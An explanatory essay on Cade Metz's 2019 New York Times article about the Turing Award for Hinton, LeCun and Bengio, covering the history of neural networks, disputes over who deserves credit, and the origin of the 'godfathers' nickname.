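# Cade Metz's 2019 New York Times article on the Turing Award for deep learning

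## What the 2019 article reported

*Three Pioneers in Artificial Intelligence Win Turing Award*, by the technology reporter Cade Metz, appeared in The New York Times on 27 March 2019. It reported that Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had won computing's highest prize for their work on neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical system of connected units that learns a task from data by adjusting the strengths of its connections. Most AI researchers had once given up on the idea, but by 2019 it dominated the field. Metz set out to explain to general readers how that had happened and who the three men were.

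The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, introduced the Turing Award in 1966. The award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, carries $1 million, which the three laureates shared. They won the 2018 award, which ACM announced in March 2019. ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019) gives the official citation, which honoured the three for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". According to ACM's press release (2019), Hinton was then a vice president and engineering fellow at Google, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and chief scientific adviser of the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI institute. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Facebook and a professor at New York University. Bengio was a professor at the University of Montreal and scientific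 director of Mila, Quebec's AI institute.

Metz knew the subject well. He joined the Times in 2017 to cover emerging technologies from San Francisco. The hiring announcement, which Chris Roush published in *NY Times hires Metz to cover emerging tech*, says he spent six years at Wired, where he was a senior staff writer covering the rise of AI, self-driving cars and virtual reality. Before that he spent a decade at PC Magazine and then worked as US editor of The Register, a British technology publication, according to Duke University's *Cade Metz, Duke English Alum, Technology Correspondent* (2021). SV Authors Fest's *Cade Metz* says the Times chose him in 2026 to open a dedicated AI beat on its Science desk. When the Times hired him in 2017, according to the announcement, he was already writing a book about a small group of AI researchers who had moved into the biggest technology companies.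 That book, *Genius Makers*, came out in March 2021. He therefore already had a longer story about a few stubborn people in hand when he wrote the 2019 article, which has much the same shape.

The article circulated under two headlines. On the day of the award, McGill University's *Three Pioneers in Artificial Intelligence Win Turing Award* (2019) linked to it under the first, and Brain Canada's *Turing Award Won by 3 Pioneers in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) linked to it under the second. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Turing Award Won by 3 Pioneers in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reprinted the opening paragraphs under the second headline, and they match the text under the first. Both headlines use the word "pioneers", which Metz never uses in the body, and the nickname "godfathers" doesn't appear in the headlines or the body.

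### How a neural network learns

Metz explained briefly that a neural network is loosely modelled on the neurons of the brain and learns particular tasks by analysing large amounts of data; for instance, it can learn to recognise spoken words from thousands of old phone calls. He contrasted this with the older way of building AI, in which programmers write the machine's behaviour by hand, one logical rule at a time. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton made the same contrast in their published Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*.

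On his home page, LeCun describes MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training a system and 10,000 for testing it. Suppose a network should output 1 for an image of a seven and 0 for anything else. On a single path through the network, a dark pixel supplies the value 1. The first connection has strength 0.5 and passes 0.5 to a unit in the middle. The second has strength 0.4 and passes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the output. The image shows a seven, so the output is 0.8 too low.

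Backpropagation calculates how much each connection contributed to such an error, working backwards from the output. In this example, the output changes by 0.5 for every unit of change in the second connection, because the value arriving there is 0.5. It changes by 0.4 for every unit of change in the first, because the second connection multiplies whatever the first passes on by 0.4. Multiplying each figure by the error of 0.8 and halving the result gives the size of each adjustment. The second connection rises by 0.2 to 0.6, and the first by 0.16 to 0.66. The same pixel now produces an output of 0.66 × 0.6, or about 0.4, up from 0.2. A real network adjusts a vast number of connections at once, with a slightly more complicated calculation at each unit, and repeats the process over all the training images. The test images then show whether it has learned what a seven looks like or has only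 memorised the sevens in the training images.

Trial and error could also adjust a network's settings in principle. *How We Finally Taught Machines to Think*, in The Walrus, illustrates this with a picture of a cat. The method is to change a setting, keep the change if the network becomes more confident that the picture shows a cat, undo it if not, and repeat. Backpropagation calculates the corrections for all the settings together, which makes it possible to train large networks.

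A convolutional network is a neural network for images that applies the same small filters across the whole picture. A filter that responds to a slanted stroke can therefore detect one anywhere in the picture, and the network has far fewer connection strengths to learn. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, where later layers combine what earlier ones have detected. Metz did not use any of these terms in his article.

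### From 2004 back to the 1970s and forward again

The article begins in 2004, when Hinton "doubled down" on neural networks, an idea that scientists had worked on for more than fifty years without getting machines to see, hear or understand language. With Canadian government money, he organised a community of academics who shared his interest, including LeCun and Bengio. Metz doesn't get to the award until the fourth paragraph. He then lists products whose development neural networks had sped up over the previous decade: face recognition, talking digital assistants, warehouse robots and self-driving cars. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the change "nothing short of a paradigm shift" and said he was in awe. Etzioni is the only one of the five people Metz quotes whose work the article doesn't connect with Hinton's.

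Metz then goes back to the early 1970s, when Hinton took up neural networks as a graduate student while most AI researchers were turning against them. His doctoral adviser doubted the choice, and Hinton says of their weekly meetings, "Sometimes it ended in a shouting match, sometimes not." Metz doesn't explain why the field had turned away. A profile of the laureates in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, gives a reason. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published a book on perceptrons, an early form of neural network, and many readers concluded from it that the whole approach was worthless.

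Metz then used LeCun's work to describe the brief revival of the late 1980s and early 1990s. After a postdoctoral year under Hinton, LeCun went to AT&T's Bell Labs in New Jersey and built a network that read handwritten letters and digits. An AT&T subsidiary sold the system to banks, and Metz wrote that at one point it processed about 10 percent of US checks. That figure probably came from LeCun, whose home page gives the same estimate. LeCun's *Biographical Sketch* gives a higher share, between 10 and 20 percent in the early 2000s, and LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner (1998) reported that the system read several million checks a day. All of these figures appear to come from people who built the system, so they are well informed but not independent.

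LeCun says the revival faded because neural networks "worked well only when you had lots of training data", and few fields had it. The article describes Bengio, who worked with LeCun at Bell Labs before taking a post in Montreal, as one of the researchers who persisted.

Metz reports that in 2004 Hinton used less than $400,000 from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) to set up a programme on what he called "neural computation and adaptive perception", and invited Bengio and LeCun to join. Metz doesn't say whether the sum covered one year or several. CIFAR's own accounts of the programme, Farrow (2019), *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*, and Sandusky (2024), *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, give no budget figure, so the number rests on Metz's reporting. It is plausible, because CIFAR pays for its fellows' travel, gives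 each a stipend and brings them together twice a year (Mann, 2019, *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*), none of which requires a laboratory budget. CIFAR also takes money from provinces, foundations, companies and individuals, so "backed by the Canadian government" is a slight simplification.

Metz writes that in 2010 Hinton and his students helped Microsoft, IBM and Google improve speech recognition, and then did much the same for images. Li Deng, who had brought Hinton's ideas to Microsoft as a speech researcher there, calls Hinton "a genius". Facebook hired LeCun in late 2013 to build a research lab. Bengio turned down job offers from the large companies, though he made deals with IBM and Microsoft, and the research he oversaw in Montreal contributed to systems for language and for generating convincing fake photographs.

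Metz ends by cautioning that these systems were "still a very long way from true intelligence". The last quotation is from Bengio, who said that human-level understanding would need "fundamental additions to this toolbox". In October 2026, Quanta Magazine reported that AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, and that human experts had since worked through the proof.

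### Three careers, one protagonist

Metz fits three biographies into about 800 words by organizing them around Hinton. LeCun's part of the story begins when he is Hinton's postdoc, and Bengio's when he is LeCun's colleague. Both then accept an invitation from Hinton. Metz calls the image recognition breakthrough "Dr. Hinton's," although he says it drew on one of LeCun's algorithms.

ACM described the same careers differently in its press release, crediting the three with "working independently and together" and listing their achievements separately. Hinton's include a 1986 paper on backpropagation, written with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams. LeCun's include convolutional networks and an early version of backpropagation, and Bengio's include a method he published in 2000 for representing word meanings as lists of numbers. The Times attributes the check reader to LeCun alone, but ACM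 also gives Bengio some of the credit because AT&T's system used his work on combining neural networks with probabilistic models of sequences.

Other accounts also suggest that LeCun and Bengio depended less on Hinton than Metz's article implies. LeCun told the Financial Times that his interest began in Paris in the 1980s, when as a student he read a debate between the linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget over how much of language is inborn. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* quotes the interview. LeCun's 1987 Paris thesis included his early version of backpropagation, and he joined Hinton's group in Toronto that same year. Wired's report on the award, *The Godfathers of the AI Boom Win Computing's Highest Honor* (2019), opens with a scene in which Bengio, a master's student in Canada, falls for an unfashionable idea, and Hinton does not appear in it.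 Metz describes Bengio as a guest of the 2004 programme, but Sandusky names him and the computer scientist David Fleet among those who proposed it with Hinton.

Other sources also report the ties Metz describes. ACM mentions LeCun's time under Hinton and the overlap at Bell Labs. University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*, published when the award was announced, quotes Hinton as saying the CIFAR money "allowed us to work together again". Starting in 2004 is defensible, but it puts Hinton at the center of everything that follows.

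### What Metz left out

Metz doesn't discuss AI risk, meaning serious harm from AI through misuse or loss of human control. He presents face recognition and undetectable fake photographs only as signs of progress. The laureates' public warnings and quarrels about AI risk became prominent later. Metz also doesn't mention that Google paid for the $1 million prize, though ACM and the University of Toronto both said so openly. Readers might have liked to know this, since he reports that Hinton worked at Google.

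Metz names none of Hinton's students. The image breakthrough of 2012 came from a network that Hinton built with two of them, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, and both ACM and the University of Toronto named them at the time of the award. Hinton gave them more credit in an interview for a University of Edinburgh history project, saying that the two students developed the network "with my help". An earlier Times article, *Scientists See Advances in Deep Learning, a Part of Artificial Intelligence* (Markoff, 2012), did credit students in a photo caption, which attributes software to "a student team" led by Hinton.

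The article also omits Hinton's middle years. CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton* lists postdoctoral work in San Diego and five years on the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University before he moved to Toronto. The 1986 backpropagation paper, the first achievement ACM lists for him, dates from before that move. The article leaves the paper out and so doesn't explain what caused the revival of the late 1980s.

Metz's account of the later and larger success has a similar gap. He quotes LeCun on the shortage of training data, the article's only technical reason for the long wait, and then writes that by the end of the decade the idea "had caught up with its potential", without saying where the data came from. ACM said that very large data sets and graphics processing units, chips that carry out many simple calculations at the same time, had both significantly advanced the laureates' work. It also named ImageNet,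 the image recognition competition in which Hinton and his two students almost halved the error rate in 2012. The article mentions neither the chips nor ImageNet, so a reader relying on it alone would attribute the change to persistence.

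## Who revived neural networks

Metz credits the success of neural networks mainly to the stubbornness of a few people. Jürgen Schmidhuber, scientific director of the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, argues that earlier inventors did much of the work for which the three laureates won prizes. Other researchers, including Hinton, say that the old methods mostly needed larger data sets and faster chips. These explanations overlap, and their proponents agree on most of the dates.

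### The persistence story

Hinton told Galanos (2024) that at Edinburgh in the early 1970s nearly everyone except David Willshaw, a postdoc, thought neural networks were a waste of time. His adviser wanted him to switch to symbolic AI, which is based on hand-written rules. Hinton would promise to switch if he had nothing to show in six months, and then ask for another six. He told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that moving to San Diego as a postdoc was "a huge liberation", because David Rumelhart and Don Norman there thought neural networks were worth considering.

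A neglected field can lose skills as well as popularity. Training a large network takes practical skill, and researchers who never try it can't teach it to their students. George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed were able to learn it as Hinton's students, and in 2009 they built a network that slightly beat the best existing technology at acoustic modelling, the first stage of speech recognition. IBM, Microsoft and Google then switched to neural networks for that stage.

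The CIFAR programme matters for the same reason. Hinton called it "crucial" in a 2014 magazine profile, which Farrow quotes, and said it worked by putting the best people in contact with one another. It was later renamed Learning in Machines & Brains, and by 2019 Bengio and LeCun were its directors. In their 2015 Nature review of deep learning, the three laureates dated the revival to about 2006 and credited a group that CIFAR had brought together.

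Journalists were already telling the story by then. *The Learning Machines* (Jones, 2014), published in Nature on 9 January 2014, called deep learning "a revival of an even older idea". Later that month, a Wired profile of Hinton said that the AI community turned its back on neural networks after their limited success in the 1980s, but "a few resolute researchers carried on" (quoted in Payne, 2014, *Geoffrey Hinton brings deep learning to Google*). Metz worked at Wired at the time and may have picked up the story there, though he could as easily have heard it from the researchers. Wired also gave a reason that he left out in 2019, which was that the computers of the early 1980s were too slow for the amounts of data that neural networks need.

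ACM told much the same story in its award announcement, placing the laureates in a small group still committed to neural networks in the early 2000s. Hinton told Sorensen (2019) that, with the prize, computer scientists had more or less accepted that "this stuff isn't crazy". *New Heroes: Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a profile from May, still tells the story this way, describing his early views as close to heresy and saying that he "kept going anyway".

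Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021) also credits the researchers' persistence but gives money a much larger part. It opens in December 2012, when Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever auctioned their new company. Hinton told Mitchell that Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid against one another in steps of a million dollars while he sat upstairs in a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe. When the price reached $44 million, he stopped the auction because he wanted to work at Google. Unlike the 2019 article, the book names the students, and it follows the later quarrels inside the companies over military contracts and biased systems. Hinton had something to sell because he had persisted, and competition between companies then spread the technology quickly.

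Hinton persisted with neural networks in general but not with backpropagation, the method that eventually won, which is a difficulty for the persistence story. In the mid-1980s he took his name off a two-volume work that featured backpropagation because he thought Boltzmann machines were a better idea. A Boltzmann machine is a network whose units switch on and off partly at random, and which learns to produce patterns like those in its training data. He told Mitchell that leaving the project "was a mistake".

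The CIFAR group's best-known technique had a similar fate. In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues showed how to pre-train a deep network one layer at a time, without labelled examples, before backpropagation adjusted the whole network. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, says that he had introduced this kind of pre-training in 1991, and that his colleague Dan Ciresan showed in 2010 that important applications didn't need it. Ciresan used plain backpropagation on fast graphics chips and set a record on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The programme's people were therefore probably a more lasting contribution than its 2006 method.

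### The older inventors

Schmidhuber had published a rival history before Wired's profile appeared. His *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013) included a timeline of deep learning that began in 1962. After the laureates' review in Nature, he complained in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* (2015) that the three "CIFAR-funded collaborators" cited one another heavily and ignored the field's pioneers. He then wrote a point-by-point critique of ACM's reasons for the 2018 award, and announced an expanded version in *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning* (2022).

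One of Schmidhuber's claims concerns deep networks. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Ukraine, published a way to train networks with several layers. Schmidhuber described their method in a reply to Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), a notice of a discussion about Hinton's Nobel Prize. The method adds one layer at a time, fits each layer by regression, and then uses separate data to remove units that don't help. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network of eight layers. The method has much the same aim as modern systems, but unlike them it doesn't pass errors back through the whole network.

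Schmidhuber credits backpropagation to Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student who published the general method in 1970. Linnainmaa was studying how rounding errors build up in long calculations, not neural networks. In 1982, Paul Werbos proposed using the method to train neural networks, extending ideas from his 1974 thesis. Hinton's paper with Rumelhart and Williams followed in 1986.

The convolutional network also had an earlier inventor, Kunihiko Fukushima. His 1979 Neocognitron alternated layers of shared filters with layers that shrank the picture. Alex Waibel combined shared filters with backpropagation for speech in 1987, and LeCun's team developed the approach for images from 1989. In Schmidhuber's account, LeCun therefore improved convolutional networks but did not invent them.

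ACM's defenders can point out that the citation, which ACM SIGAI reproduces, doesn't call anyone the sole inventor of anything. The press release is harder to defend because it dates the use of neural networks for recognising patterns to the 1980s, at least twenty years too late, and lists convolutional networks among LeCun's achievements without mentioning Fukushima.

Hinton himself replied in 2020, after Schmidhuber had criticised another of Hinton's prizes. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) quotes him as writing, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the 1986 paper didn't cite earlier inventors because he and his co-authors didn't know about them. He did claim to have shown clearly that backpropagation could learn useful internal representations, which made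 it popular.

For a small demonstration, Hinton turned family trees into 112 statements of three terms each, such as a person, a relationship and a second person. He trained the network on 104 of them to predict the third term from the first two, and kept the other eight for testing. The network represented each person by six numbers, some of which came to represent nationality, generation and branch of the family, though nobody had programmed those ideas in. One of Nature's referees later told Hinton that this example had persuaded him to accept the paper.

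Hinton and Schmidhuber agree on nearly every question about backpropagation that dates can settle. Schmidhuber accepts that the experiments of the 1980s showed that the method could learn useful representations. His remaining complaint is that Hinton's later surveys still left out Linnainmaa. Hinton says he didn't know about the earlier work, which explains the omission from the original paper much better than the omission from the surveys. According to Analytics India Magazine, Schmidhuber answered that Hinton hadn't challenged any of his facts.

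Schmidhuber has a personal stake in who gets credit. He also claims that his own work from 1990 and 1991 included early versions of generative adversarial networks (which produce realistic images) and transformers (the design behind large language models). Whether he is right depends on how similar two methods must be to count as the same invention. His claims for Linnainmaa and Fukushima deserve more trust, because the publication dates are easy to check and he gains less from crediting other people.

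### Was the field really abandoned?

The persistence story depends on a period of neglect, which people usually date from Minsky and Papert's 1969 book on perceptrons. Among other things, they proved that a network with one layer of adjustable connections can't tell whether two inputs are the same. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ t and 0 otherwise, where x₁ and x₂ are inputs of 0 or 1, w₁ and w₂ are connection strengths, and t is a threshold. Two zeros must produce 1, so t ≤ 0. Two ones must produce 1, so w₁ + w₂ ≥ t. A one and a zero, in either order, must produce 0, so w₁ and w₂ are each less than t, and their sum is less than 2t. Since t ≤ 0, 2t ≤ t, so the sum is also less than t, which contradicts w₁ + w₂ ≥ t.

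An extra layer removes the problem. Hinton pointed out to Galanos that Minsky and Papert never proved that deeper networks were useless. They had no learning method for such networks and implied that nobody would find one. Hinton's fellow students still told him that the book had proved that neural networks were nonsense.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran examined this gap between the proof and its reputation in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). He interviewed participants, studied the publications of the time, and found that researchers could interpret the proofs in several ways. The interpretation that neural networks were finished prevailed because researchers in symbolic AI were gaining money, posts and authority, and needed to justify them. When neural networks returned in the 1980s, accounts of the controversy changed again to suit the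 new situation.

Schmidhuber says that deep learning research was "alive and kicking" in the 1960s and 1970s, especially outside the English-speaking world. The work of Ivakhnenko and Fukushima supports this. Hinton's memories of Edinburgh are probably accurate too, but they describe one department in a country that Hinton says had room for only one ideology. The researchers in "the field" who turned away from neural networks were mostly British and American.

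Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières studied the later comeback in *Neurons Spike Back* (2018). They mapped which authors were cited together in scientific papers, and used interviews to trace the rivalry between symbolic AI and neural networks. They concluded that large data sets and growing computing power had let researchers revive ideas from cybernetics, the postwar study of machines that adjust their own behaviour. Their history acknowledges the role of determined individuals, but it attributes much more of the revival to data and computing power than Metz does.

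### Data and chips

Hinton largely agrees with them. He told Mitchell that after 1986 he and his colleagues thought they had solved everything, and that in a sense they had: "It's just we needed more data and more compute." It took them years to realise that this was the main problem. LeCun made the point about data in the 2019 article. Stephen Grossberg, in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, disputes much of the credit given to Hinton but says that huge databases and supercomputers made deep learning possible.

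This explanation fits the timing well. Speech recognition came before image recognition because a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, had given speech researchers millions of examples. Graphics chips, developed for video games, ran neural networks about thirty times as fast as before, by Hinton's estimate.

It does less to explain who succeeded. At a 2009 conference, Hinton told about a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's graphics chips, then asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company refused. ImageNet's image recognition contest, which began in 2010, gave every vision lab access to the same pictures. The best systems used other methods, and their error rates were levelling off at about 25 percent. LeCun saw that a neural network could win, but he couldn't get any of his students or postdocs to enter.

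### AlexNet, part by part

AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest, was a breakthrough that depended on many people. Each system had to sort photographs into a thousand categories, and it made an error if the right category wasn't among its five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The list below draws on their paper, Schmidhuber's history and Hinton's account to Mitchell.

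| Part of AlexNet | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Shared filters, with layers that shrink the picture | Fukushima, 1979 |
| Backpropagation for such networks, applied to images | LeCun's team, from 1989 |
| Rectified units | Fukushima, 1969; Hinton suggested them for AlexNet |
| Dropout | Hinton's group; Stephen Hanson published a related method in 1990 |
| Training on large patches of each image | Hinton |
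| The idea of entering, and part of the design | Sutskever |
| Fast code for two graphics chips | Krizhevsky |
| 1.2 million labelled training images | Fei-Fei Li and the ImageNet team |
| The graphics chips | Nvidia |

A rectified unit passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Older networks often used sigmoid units, which turn every input into a number between 0 and 1. A sigmoid unit's output changes by at most a quarter of the change in its input. Backpropagation multiplies these fractions layer by layer, so after seven layers the correction could shrink to 1/4⁷ of its original size, or less than a ten-thousandth, unless large connection strengths made up for it. An active rectified unit doesn't shrink the correction. Dropout switches off units at random during training so the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Hinton says it improved the result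 by about one percentage point.

Hinton also says that he "didn't really want to work on" the project. Sutskever pushed for it, and Krizhevsky, whom Hinton calls a wizard programmer, wrote the code and ran it on two chips in his bedroom. In his one sentence on the system, Metz credits only Hinton and LeCun. LeCun belongs there, but Metz leaves out Sutskever, Krizhevsky and Fukushima.

DanNet, which Ciresan built in Schmidhuber's group, won contests before AlexNet did. Like AlexNet, it was a convolutional network that ran on graphics chips. It won four contests between May 2011 and September 2012, and in one of them it recognised traffic signs better than people did. That contest had only 43 categories, though, compared with ImageNet's thousand. After AlexNet's win, prominent sceptics such as Jitendra Malik and Andrew Zisserman told Hinton's team that it had been right. Within about a year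 Zisserman's group was building better networks than Hinton's.

### The 2024 Nobel Prize

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* gives the reason as "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The word "inventions" made the question of who did the work first harder to avoid than in 2019.

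Hopfield won the prize for a network that stores patterns and recalls a whole one from a damaged or partial version. In his March 2025 reply to Bradford, Schmidhuber wrote that Shun-Ichi Amari had published essentially the same network in 1972, ten years before Hopfield, and called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". He did grant that Hopfield had added an analysis of how many patterns the network can store, and had found a quantity that can only fall as its units change one at a time. A network of n on-off units has only 2ⁿ possible states, so this means it must eventually settle.

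The dates support Amari's claim to priority, but plagiarism is a much more serious charge. Schmidhuber notes that Hopfield cited later papers by Amari on another subject. This shows that Hopfield knew of Amari, but it doesn't show that he had read the 1972 paper.

Grossberg also claimed priority, based on models he had published from 1967 onwards. In October 2024, the physicist Sara Solla replied on the same mailing list that Hopfield's 1982 paper had 27,946 citations, while the 1983 paper by Grossberg and Michael Cohen had 3,344. Grossberg responded that discovery and marketing are different things. He is right that citation counts measure influence and can't show who came first, but influence may be what a prize committee wants to reward.

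Solla also reminded him that Hinton's prize was for the Boltzmann machine, not backpropagation. That answers one objection but raises another, because Hinton described Boltzmann machines to Galanos as "a great idea that never worked that well". In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that it wasn't entirely clear what Hinton had won for. He also quoted Hanson, a long-time defender of Hinton, as agreeing that the committee didn't know the history very well. In the University of Toronto's *In his words*, Hinton called the prize a recognition of "a large community of people" and thanked Rumelhart and Terry Sejnowski, who had worked with him on Boltzmann machines.

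The argument has since gained commercial backing. In September 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI hired Schmidhuber as chief scientific adviser. Its announcement, *The Next Frontier* (2026), credits Fukushima with the convolutional network and Amari with the Hopfield network, and claims that Japan "sparked" the AI revolution. The announcement adds no new evidence about who did what, and the company has an obvious interest in crediting Japan.

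### What should earn the credit

If credit belongs to whoever published an idea first, then Linnainmaa, Ivakhnenko, Fukushima and Amari have strong claims, and the laureates deserve less of the credit. Publication dates make this rule fairly easy to apply, but it can be harsh. In 1973 Hinton built a network with a short-term memory made of rapidly changing connections, and he gave a talk about it that he thinks nobody understood. He gets no credit for this work under the rule because he never published it.

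A rule that rewards making a method work would favour the family-tree experiment, LeCun's check reader, DanNet and AlexNet. It would also move much of the credit for 2012 from Hinton to his students. The machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2017) would split the credit, because he considers an idea, its communication and its implementation equally important. Metz praised keeping a field alive while it was unpopular, which none of the three quite covers.

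Linnainmaa's priority doesn't refute Metz, because Metz was writing about the revival of neural networks, not their invention. Evidence that neural networks would have come back at about the same time without the three laureates would refute him. DanNet's victories in 2011 are the best evidence of that kind, because Schmidhuber's group won them outside the CIFAR programme and without ImageNet. But DanNet was a convolutional network trained on images by backpropagation, an approach LeCun's team had used from 1989. Schmidhuber, who had been working on neural networks since the 1980s, was also one of the people who carried on with them.

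## Where the name "godfathers" came from

The nickname "godfathers" was in use before the Turing Award. Wired was calling Hinton a godfather almost six years earlier, and a conference organiser gave the name to all three men before they won. Later coverage often wrongly ties the nickname to the award, and at least one writer has wrongly credited The New York Times with it. Metz didn't use the word in his 2019 article.

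### From one man to three

In May 2013, soon after Google bought Hinton's company, Wired wrote that he was "widely known as the godfather of neural networks". "Widely known" suggests that the name was already in use, at least among researchers, though journalists also write such phrases to give a new nickname some authority.

The name spread in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. AlphaGo relied partly on deep learning, and Hinton was an obvious person to explain it. *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ*, an interview in the Canadian magazine *Maclean's*, introduced him as "the godfather of 'deep learning'". On 16 March, the day after the match ended, the University of Toronto issued a media release headlined *Geoffrey Hinton: The Godfather of Deep Learning*.

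Hinton's university kept using the name. It began a notice about a Daily Telegraph profile of him with his "godfather" nickname. The profile probably dates from 2017, because the notice calls Toronto's Vector Institute "newly created" and the institute opened late that year. In *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton* (2018), the university again called him the "godfather" of deep learning while summarising a profile in the magazine Toronto Life. The online text of that profile, Onstad (2018), *Mr. Robot*, doesn't contain the word, so the university, which has good reason to promote its professors, seems to have added it.

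By about the end of 2018, before the award, Wikipedia's article on Hinton reported that some people called him the "Godfather of Deep Learning", and gave five citations. The sentence before it contained a criticism that counts against the nickname: his 1986 paper on backpropagation "did not cite the inventor of the method".

The plural "godfathers" also predates the award. RE•WORK, a technology conference company, wrote on its blog that it had brought the "Godfathers of AI" together for their first joint panel, in Montreal. The post gives no year, but it advertises discounted tickets until 20 October, and LeCun says in it that programs for the video game StarCraft are not nearly at human level. DeepMind announced in January 2019 that its StarCraft program had beaten professional players, so the panel took place in autumn 2018 at the latest, and more likely in 2017.

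"Godfathers" was then only one of several names for the group. RE•WORK's interviewer also called them the "three amigos of deep learning", and the same post called them pioneers. McBride, Mouallem and Semeniuk (2018) wrote of three "founding fathers of deep learning" in *Canada's AI explosion*, on CIFAR's website. Onstad reported that people in the technology industry spoke of a "Canadian AI mafia", which included LeCun although he worked in New York. The three jokingly called themselves the "deep learning conspiracy", and Schmidhuber used the name against them in the title of his 2015 critique.

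### The week of the award

ACM announced the prize on 27 March 2019 under the headline "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution Receive ACM A.M. Turing Award". Several news outlets used "godfathers" instead. Wired wrote of "The Godfathers of the AI Boom". Bloomberg and The Verge used the word in their headlines and stories, and both presented it as an existing nickname. Bloomberg's *Three 'Godfathers of Deep Learning' Selected for Turing Award* said people "often" referred to the three that way, while The Verge said they were "sometimes" called the godfathers of AI.

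BGR's *The 'godfathers of AI' just won this year's Turing Award* (2019) uses the name in its headline but not in the story. On 2 April, Vanian (2019) wrote in Fortune's newsletter *Eye on A.I* that the three were "otherwise known as the 'godfathers of deep learning'". Bloomberg, The Verge and Fortune did not name anyone who had called them godfathers before. Without RE•WORK's post, it would be reasonable to suspect that reporters had invented the plural that week and presented it as an existing name.

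Other outlets avoided "godfathers". Metz's article and the Associated Press story both appeared under headlines about pioneers. The Christian Science Monitor ran the Associated Press story as *Artificial intelligence pioneers awarded tech's 'Nobel Prize'*, and it ran in the Philippines as *Artificial intelligence pioneers win tech's 'Nobel Prize'*. Because the Associated Press supplies stories to newspapers in many countries, "pioneers" may well have reached more readers that day than "godfathers". At the University of Toronto, Sorensen used "godfather", but only for Hinton.

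Before the award in March 2019, the plural "godfathers" had appeared only on a conference blog and perhaps in talk among researchers. Within a week, at least five news outlets had printed it. ACM's use of "Fathers" may have encouraged them, since the words are so similar, but no reporter has said so. Less than a year later, Synced's *AAAI 2020* (2020) introduced the men as "The Godfathers of AI and 2018 ACM Turing Award winners", with the nickname capitalized like a formal title and without quotation marks.

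### How the Times got the credit

The mistake about the Times appeared within a week. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, published McLellan (2019), *Geoff Hinton, Yann LeCun, and Yoshua Bengio Win 2019 Turing Award*, on its blog on 3 April. McLellan wrote that, according to The New York Times, the three were the "Godfathers of Deep Learning", and joked that this was "presumably in the non-mafia sense".

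McLellan had probably been reading Bloomberg. The phrase he put in quotation marks is in Bloomberg's headline. He also quoted Hinton as predicting that "conscious, rational reasoning is not separate from deep learning", which comes from an interview Hinton gave Bloomberg before the announcement. McLellan got the year of the award wrong too, so a mistake about the newspaper would not be surprising.

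On the day of the award, the technology forum Slashdot posted the opening of Metz's article under its "Three Pioneers" headline and, just below, linked to Wired's story about the "Godfathers of the AI Boom". Somebody who skimmed the page could easily have made the same mistake and attributed Wired's headline to the Times.

In May 2023 Fortune got the date wrong, reporting that the trio "earned the nickname in 2019 when they won the prestigious Turing Award". Vanian had told Fortune's own readers in the week after the award that the three already had it. Verdict later wrote that people hailed them as godfathers "after winning the Turing Award", which is easier to defend because many outlets did call them that afterwards. But a reader would still take it to mean that the name began with the prize.

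The errors matter because attributing the nickname to the Turing Award or The New York Times makes it sound official, as if it reflected the judgement of a prize committee or a careful newspaper. ACM's committee never chose the word, and the earliest known use of the plural was in publicity for a conference.

### What "godfather" claims

A pioneer is someone who was early, and a field can have any number of them, so calling Hinton, LeCun and Bengio pioneers doesn't reduce the credit due to Fukushima or Linnainmaa. "Godfather" implies more, though exactly what depends on which kind of godfather the reader has in mind.

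In a church, a godfather promises to help bring up someone else's child. This suits the three men rather well, since they didn't invent neural networks but did look after the idea when few others wanted it. Hinton has given a similar explanation. When Steven Bartlett asked him in a June 2025 podcast interview why people called him the godfather of AI, he answered that there "weren't that many people who believed that we could make neural networks work" (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). He didn't say there who had started the name.

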